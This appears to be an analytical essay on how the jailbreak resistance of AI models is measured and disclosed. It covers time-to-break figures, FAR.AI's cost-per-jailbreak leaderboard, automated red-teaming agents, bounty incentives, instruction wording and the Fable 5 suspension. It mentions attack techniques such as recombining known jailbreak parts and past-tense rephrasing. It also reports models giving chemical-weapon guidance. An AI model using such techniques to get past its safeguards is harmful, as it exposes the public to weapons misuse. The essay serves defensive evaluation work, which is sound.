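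For some products, an attack's score partly reflects how hard the attack is to repeat. For hardware, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) also considers how many samples of the device the attacker needs. An attack that destroys five devices before it works on a sixth is expensive to repeat. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent might be the number of accounts an attacker loses before the attack works.

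Another European standard, iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), fixes the effort in advance. It defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so that evaluators can plan an evaluation of known length. This makes products easier to compare and prevents a manufacturer from ending the test early because the results look good, or extending it until a bad result seems less important. But an evaluator who is close to breaking a product's security may have to stop, as the AI Security Institute did when its initial testing window on Fable 5 ended.

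### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known figures for AI models come from the AI Security Institute, whose red team asked two leading models, released six months apart, for help with biological weapons. Finding a universal jailbreak took about ten minutes of expert time for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

Testers broke the first model with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent a new one for the second, which largely explains why the time rose from minutes to hours. The increase is real progress, because a beginner can look up a public attack, whereas the institute expects that inventing one like the second would take a beginner far longer than seven hours. But if somebody published the new jailbreak and the company didn't fix the flaw, breaking the second model might also take only ten minutes.

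The team attacked each model only once for this comparison, so luck could also have affected the ratio. If each model had a constant chance of being broken per unit of time, the 95% confidence interval for a measured ratio of 40 would run from about 1 to about 1,600. Luck matters less for the first model because the team used a known attack, but a different expert might have broken the second in two hours or in 20.

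In a talk published in December 2025, Xander Davies, who leads the red team, called time to break a "pretty rough metric" (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*, transcript). The time depends on what the attacker wants. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. It also varied by company, from about 30 minutes for some companies' models to five hours for others. A company that published only its longest time would give a misleading picture of how quickly its model can be broken for other requests.

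A cleverer model doesn't necessarily take longer to break. In a public competition, the AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science exam with how well they resisted attack. Differences in exam scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. The institute thinks some models take longer to break mainly because their developers put more work into the safeguards.

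In 2026, the same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, slightly less than the seven for the earlier model. The difference doesn't mean that safeguards had got worse, since the requests were about a different subject. If non-biological requests had typically taken about ten minutes, six hours suggests that OpenAI had greatly strengthened its safeguards against hacking requests.

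The attackers had probably improved too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. The time needed to break a model depends on both changes, so if the safeguards become twice as hard to break while the team becomes twice as fast, it stays at six hours. The team could measure the safeguards alone by repeating its old attacks on each new model, although the company may have trained the model to resist those specific attacks.

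The recorded time also leaves out the work done beforehand. By the time of the talk, the team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies. Much of that practice counts as part of the effort behind a break that took seven hours, under the definition that Littlewood and colleagues proposed. A criminal without such practice might need months, while one who has spent two years attacking other models may be as quick as the government's team.

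### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, measures effort in money instead of hours. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026, reports tests of four models under identical conditions. The researchers split known jailbreaks into their basic parts and wrote software to recombine them. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts on subjects including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The score was the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with the same software.

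Grok 4.5 was the weakest against jailbreaks. An attack that worked on it in every field cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

The $58 is the estimated price of an attack that worked, while the $14,000 is a lower limit from a search that found nothing. The true price in the second case could be $15,000 or $15 million, or there may be no such jailbreak to find with these methods. The real costs of jailbreaking the models may therefore differ by much more than the factor of 240 between the two figures.

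All the prices are for an attacker who makes little effort beyond running FAR.AI's software. With expert help, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold, and FAR.AI also kept some attacks out of the test. But an attacker without the software would first have to build something similar. That may not be hard when the target is one of the weakest models, since some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

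Even $14,000 is small compared with the budgets in some threat models. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, enough to pay for this search twice. The novice would presumably have to spend most of that on equipment and materials, but several people could share the cost of a jailbreak, or one person could find it and sell it. A company that wanted to rely on this cost to deter attackers would have to show that its model resists someone who spends the threat model's whole budget.

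FAR.AI's method makes models easier to compare than separate counts of hours by each company. The researchers ran the same attacks on all four models, so readers can see which were weaker even if the dollar figures are wrong by a large factor. The ranking also shows where an attacker would go. Someone who needs help with a cyberattack and finds that Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, so the amount an attacker must spend to break Anthropic's model matters less if another capable model costs $24 to break.

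### When software does the work

FAR.AI's prices are low because software did most of the work. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out steps by themselves, are now taking over more of it. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, whose company built one of these agents, say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) that the agent reduces weeks of a red-teamer's work to hours.

That makes older hour counts weaker evidence. Suppose a red team worked by hand for 3,000 hours without breaking the safeguards, and attackers later get a tool that makes each hour ten times as productive. The red team's 3,000 hours then equal only 300 hours with the tool. Although the safeguards and the test result haven't changed, the upper limit on the rate of breaks rises from one per 1,000 hours to one per 100, and 10,000 hours of attack after release could produce about 100 breaks instead of ten.

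Under the Common Criteria manual, evaluators testing a product built from parts that have already passed don't normally have to reconsider flaws that were publicly known before the earlier tests. They do if new technology has made a flaw much easier to exploit. For AI models, such technology may arrive several times a year, and under a similar rule a company would have to repeat its tests even if it hadn't changed the model.

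Red teams can use the same tools to run much longer tests. Human testers could not feasibly complete the 584,000 hours in the earlier example, but 1,000 copies of an AI agent could do so in 24 days. If each copy were as good as a human expert and worked independently, the company could be 95% confident that 10,000 hours of similar attacks had less than a 5% chance of breaking the model.

The copies would not be independent, though, because they would all come from the same AI model and tend to try the same things. If the agent never tries putting a request into the past tense, running it for another 500,000 hours won't help. A company could get more from its testing hours by using several different AI models with different starting points, and by asking people to try what the machines haven't.

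Attackers can run the agents too, and may have newer ones. If a company tests in June with the best tools available, its results don't cover tools that appear in October.

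## Incentives: what testers gain by finding or missing a flaw

A company can run an AI agent for as long as it wants, but human testers decide how long to look for flaws and what to do with the ones they find. Both decisions depend partly on what the testers stand to gain. A skilled red team with plenty of time may still find little if nobody on it benefits from finding more, and finding a flaw doesn't help the developer if the tester doesn't report it.

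### What a test pilot and a red-teamer have at stake

A test pilot is aboard the aircraft and so has a strong reason to want it to be safe. But this protects passengers only from faults that are likely to hurt a test pilot. If a fault destroys one flight in 100,000, a pilot who makes 1,000 test flights has about a 1% chance of dying from it, while an airline fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would lose about 15 aircraft a year. A fault that an expert can handle and a line pilot can't also poses little danger to the test pilot. Boeing tried out the MCAS fault in a simulator, where nobody is in danger.

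A manufacturer's test pilot also works for a company that wants its aircraft certified on time. Being aboard gives the pilot a reason to find faults, but it gives colleagues on the ground no reason to report them. Boeing apparently never told the FAA about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds. Aviation partly solves this by having the regulator's own pilots fly some of the tests. The EASA pilot who flew the A380's engine cuts did not work for Airbus.

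A red-teamer who misses a flaw risks very little. If a criminal uses it a year later, nobody can say which of several hundred testers should have found it. The developer often pays for the test and would like to report that the safeguards held. But it also has reason to want flaws found before release, when it can repair them quietly, because a flaw that strangers find later may drive away customers or force it to withdraw the product.

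An attacker may also have much more to gain than a tester. Someone working only for a prize should keep searching as long as the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it in the next hour is more than they could earn in that hour elsewhere. For an expert who could earn $150 an hour, a $25,000 prize justifies searching if the chance of success is at least 0.6% per hour, or an average search of up to 167 hours. An attacker who values time equally but expects to make $1 million from the same jailbreak can justify searching with a chance as low as 0.015% per hour, or an average search of nearly 6,700 hours.

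### Salary, hourly contract, prize and contest

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found incentives for red-teamers ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. The time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

A salary suits slow work, since an employee can spend three months on an idea that comes to nothing and still get paid. But salaried red-teamers report to managers who may have a launch date to meet, and testers who keep delaying launches may worry about their careers.

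Contractors paid by the hour earn the same whether or not they find a flaw. They also earn as much for repeating old tricks as for inventing new ones, so a large number of paid hours doesn't show that anybody tried hard. Contractors also want the client to hire them again. The safest report for them lists several small flaws, because an empty report may make them look lazy and a finding that stops a launch may make them unpopular.

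Testers who are paid a prize for each finding look for whatever earns the most for the least work, and they stop when the easy flaws run out. They may split one flaw into several reports, or leave out whatever doesn't qualify. Someone who gets a model to answer four out of five dangerous questions has learned something the developer needs to know, but may earn nothing for reporting it.

In a public contest, each entrant also has to beat the others. If ten equally good people compete for one $25,000 prize, each can expect $2,500 on average, which pays for about 17 hours at $150 an hour. More entrants bring more variety, but the prize still covers only about 167 hours of work in total, the same as for one person with no rivals.

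Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 drew about 3,700 hours of work for $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 an hour, so many entrants must have had motives other than money, such as curiosity or reputation. But even enthusiastic testers may not search thoroughly. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) draw on an earlier survey to note that crowd-workers tend to test the easiest vulnerabilities, while the experts come mostly from universities and AI companies. They warn that such exercises can become "security theater", which a company stages to calm public worries about its product.

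### When nobody claims the prize

In the 1990s, companies selling encryption often advertised it by offering money to anyone who could break it. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) that a product that survives such a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that was never put through one.

Schneier had three main objections. The rules were usually unfair, because organisers withheld details that a real attacker could obtain. Nobody supervised the analysis, so ten experts might have worked on an unbroken product, or none. The prizes were also too small, because breaking a serious system can take an expert months, and other work could bring more money or respect.

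He imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who could break into his house and steal a book. If the book was still there at the end, it might be because no competent burglar had heard of the offer or had time to try. Or perhaps one had got in, looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

Four years later, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a way to learn something from an unclaimed reward. His *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) measures a system's security by how much it would cost to find and exploit a flaw. If a company offers a reward R for a flaw and nobody claims it, the cost C of finding one is presumably higher:

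C > R

If C were lower, somebody could have profited by finding the flaw and collecting the reward. The company can roughly estimate C by starting with a small reward and raising it until somebody claims it. It doesn't have to count the testers' hours or judge their skill, because testers consider both when deciding whether to pursue the reward.

This partly answers Schneier, since a large unclaimed reward is better evidence than a small one. But the inference works only if enough capable people know about the offer, can enter, and have no better buyer for what they find. In Schneier's example, too few capable burglars knew about the offer, and the burglars had a better buyer.

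### OpenAI's rewards for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI's series of bounty offers can test these conditions. In July, OpenAI (2025) invited applications to search for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological and chemical dangers. Its August call for GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) offered the same rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions, and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward.

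| Offer | What the jailbreak must do | Top reward | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Answer ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 to the first person | $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| August 2025, GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 to the first person | The same |
| April 2026, GPT-5.5 | Answer five questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000 to the first person | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
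| July 2026 onwards, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

The offers meet the first condition well, because OpenAI announced them publicly and the technology press covered them. They meet the second less well, because OpenAI invited a list of trusted testers, vetted everyone else who applied, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep what they learned secret. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reports that the GPT-5.5 test ran for three months and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, one of OpenAI's applications.

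Companies have good reasons to vet people before inviting them to extract instructions for biological weapons, but vetting and secrecy keep some capable people out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote a commenter who said the subject was very much their field but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

It is hard to know whether anyone can get a better price for a jailbreak elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks on a black market if they have no well-paid legitimate way to report them. Many jailbreakers publish on X, where they earn attention rather than money. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak to build a weapon won't sell it for $50,000 or announce that it exists.

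The reward is also worth less to a tester than the advertised sum. Suppose an able tester thinks she has a 50% chance of finding a jailbreak, a 20% chance of being first if she finds one, and an 80% chance that OpenAI would then accept it. The expected value of the $25,000 reward to her is $25,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = $2,000, and that of the $50,000 reward is $4,000. If every tester estimates the same odds, an unclaimed reward shows only that the search would cost more than its expected value.

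The difference matters for Clymer and colleagues' safety case, in which a novice has up to $30,000 to spend. If Schechter's conditions held perfectly, an unclaimed reward of $50,000 would show that the novice couldn't afford to find a jailbreak, but an unclaimed reward of $4,000 would not.

Outsiders also have to know whether the reward is still unclaimed. OpenAI's NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner can't announce a success without permission. Unless the company publishes the result of each round, outsiders can't tell whether nobody won the reward or the company paid it without announcing it.

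In 2026, Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks also requires researchers to be accepted and sign an NDA. The channel it opened for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the model's suspension has neither requirement. Anyone can submit a report, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same flaw. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that this channel pays nothing. By Schechter's reasoning, a lack of reports there would show only that finding a jailbreak costs at least as much as the gain to a researcher's reputation is worth.

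### What the instructions tell testers to find

A tester's instructions define what counts as a finding, and therefore what the tester is paid or thanked for. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues published an experiment on how much the wording matters. They used AI models as the attackers so they could change only the instructions.

The researchers started with five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. A model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. Each request was broad, intermediate or specific. For physical harm, the broad version named only that kind of harm, the intermediate one named loss of life, and the specific one also named instructions for making ricin, a poison.

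This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the attacking model wrote 100 prompts to use against five target models, and a program revised the prompts to make them more effective. Of the 22,500 planned attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model graded the answers.

| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Broad request | 18.3% |
| Intermediate request | 16.1% |
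| Specific request | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The gap between broad and specific requests was larger in some cases than the averages show. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when they named ricin. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a well-guarded danger triggered refusals that a vaguer request avoided. For psychological harm, however, specific requests did best across the five models, with 22.7% of attacks succeeding.

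Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31, so the choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. Only some of the five original texts had them, so another difference between the texts could explain the results. People may also react differently from models. A definition of harm might make an attacking model more cautious because of its safety training, but it might help a person understand the task.

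If the results do apply to people, a developer could lower the number of findings by leaving examples out of the instructions, without asking anybody to try less hard. Instructions without examples produced about a third fewer successful attacks than instructions with them. A developer might leave examples out by accident, but readers can't check whether it left them out unless it publishes the instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing their main features when the exact text would help an attacker.

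### When a finding goes no further

Someone who finds a jailbreak without being invited to test the model may have good reasons to stay silent. Trying to get harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, so the company can close the finder's account. The finder may also face legal action, because companies' promises to protect security researchers often exclude jailbreaks.

A tester who finds a flaw may also have nobody to report it to. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product route and found a thumbs-down button with no acknowledgement and no way to describe the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal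 jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

People who reach a company may have to accept its judgement of how serious the flaw is. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. They are describing their own frustrations, and FAR.AI would probably benefit from stronger rights for testers. But Anthropic's NDA supports part of their complaint, since it covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

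Silence of this kind weakens a passed test as much as lack of skill does. In Kaur's formula, q1 is the chance that a team breaks an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If r is the chance that the public hears about a successful attack, then hearing nothing changes the odds that the system is unsafe as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − r × q1) / (1 − r × q0)

The strong team has a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.1. If the public always hears about its successes, hearing nothing lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the public hears about only half of them, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to 37%. Silence is even less reassuring if serious findings are less likely to be made public than trivial ones.

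Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover harmful answers and full prompts. But they want testers to be free to tell governments and other affected companies about a flaw, and to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected developer at once. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, taking reports of flaws and arranging repairs. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre, although it depends on companies choosing to cooperate.

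### Fable 5 after its launch

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June after a finding that Amazon's researchers made outside its bounty. According to news reports and Anthropic's own statements, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the government shut down access to Fable 5, but the order was narrower than that.

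Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Anthropic received the order on Friday afternoon, and users lost access at about 10 p.m. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin returning the next day.

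The two sides disagree about what happened in between. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without giving details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. An unnamed source said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had got into Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

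Amazon's motives were mixed too. It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money by reporting the flaw, which makes the report more credible. But it also sells its own AI models. Politico's source, quoted by Nolan, said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion. If so, the company may simply have been answering an important customer's question.

People also disagree about whether Amazon found a serious flaw. The government treated the finding as a threat to national security. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending computer systems need to ask. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's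 draft scale for jailbreaks gives the lowest grade to those that add nothing to attackers' existing tools, so Amazon's finding would presumably get that grade.

The testers before launch weren't necessarily careless. They were looking mainly for a universal jailbreak, and nobody has reported that Amazon found one. Some of them might have seen the same behaviour and thought it too minor to report. But the government had helped to test the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and three days after the launch it acted on a flaw that the test hadn't counted. A pass shows little unless the people relying on it have agreed beforehand what would count as a failure.

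### Insiders who can publish

Insiders can also be trustworthy testers. People who work for a developer, or under contract to it, can test a model before its release, turn off its safeguards, read the design documents and use accounts that won't be banned. They may have months to test, whereas an independent critic may have an evening and a $20 subscription. They can also get a flaw fixed by talking directly to an engineer, while Barton-Cooper couldn't get a reply to his email. At Boeing, insiders discovered the slow response six years before the first crash, when no outsider could have tested the system.

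Access helped Boeing's people find the problem, but didn't ensure that anyone outside the company heard about it. Two recent arrangements try to give testers both access and the right to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

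OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A short delay is reasonable while a company repairs a flaw. If the delay lasts past the launch, people must decide whether to rely on the model before they can read the assessment.

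If such rights raised the chance that the public hears of a successful attack from 50% to 90%, hearing nothing from the strong team would lower the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 17%, instead of to 37%. The assessors' independence still depends partly on the company, because METR's staff are inside Anthropic with its permission. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't refuse its examiners.
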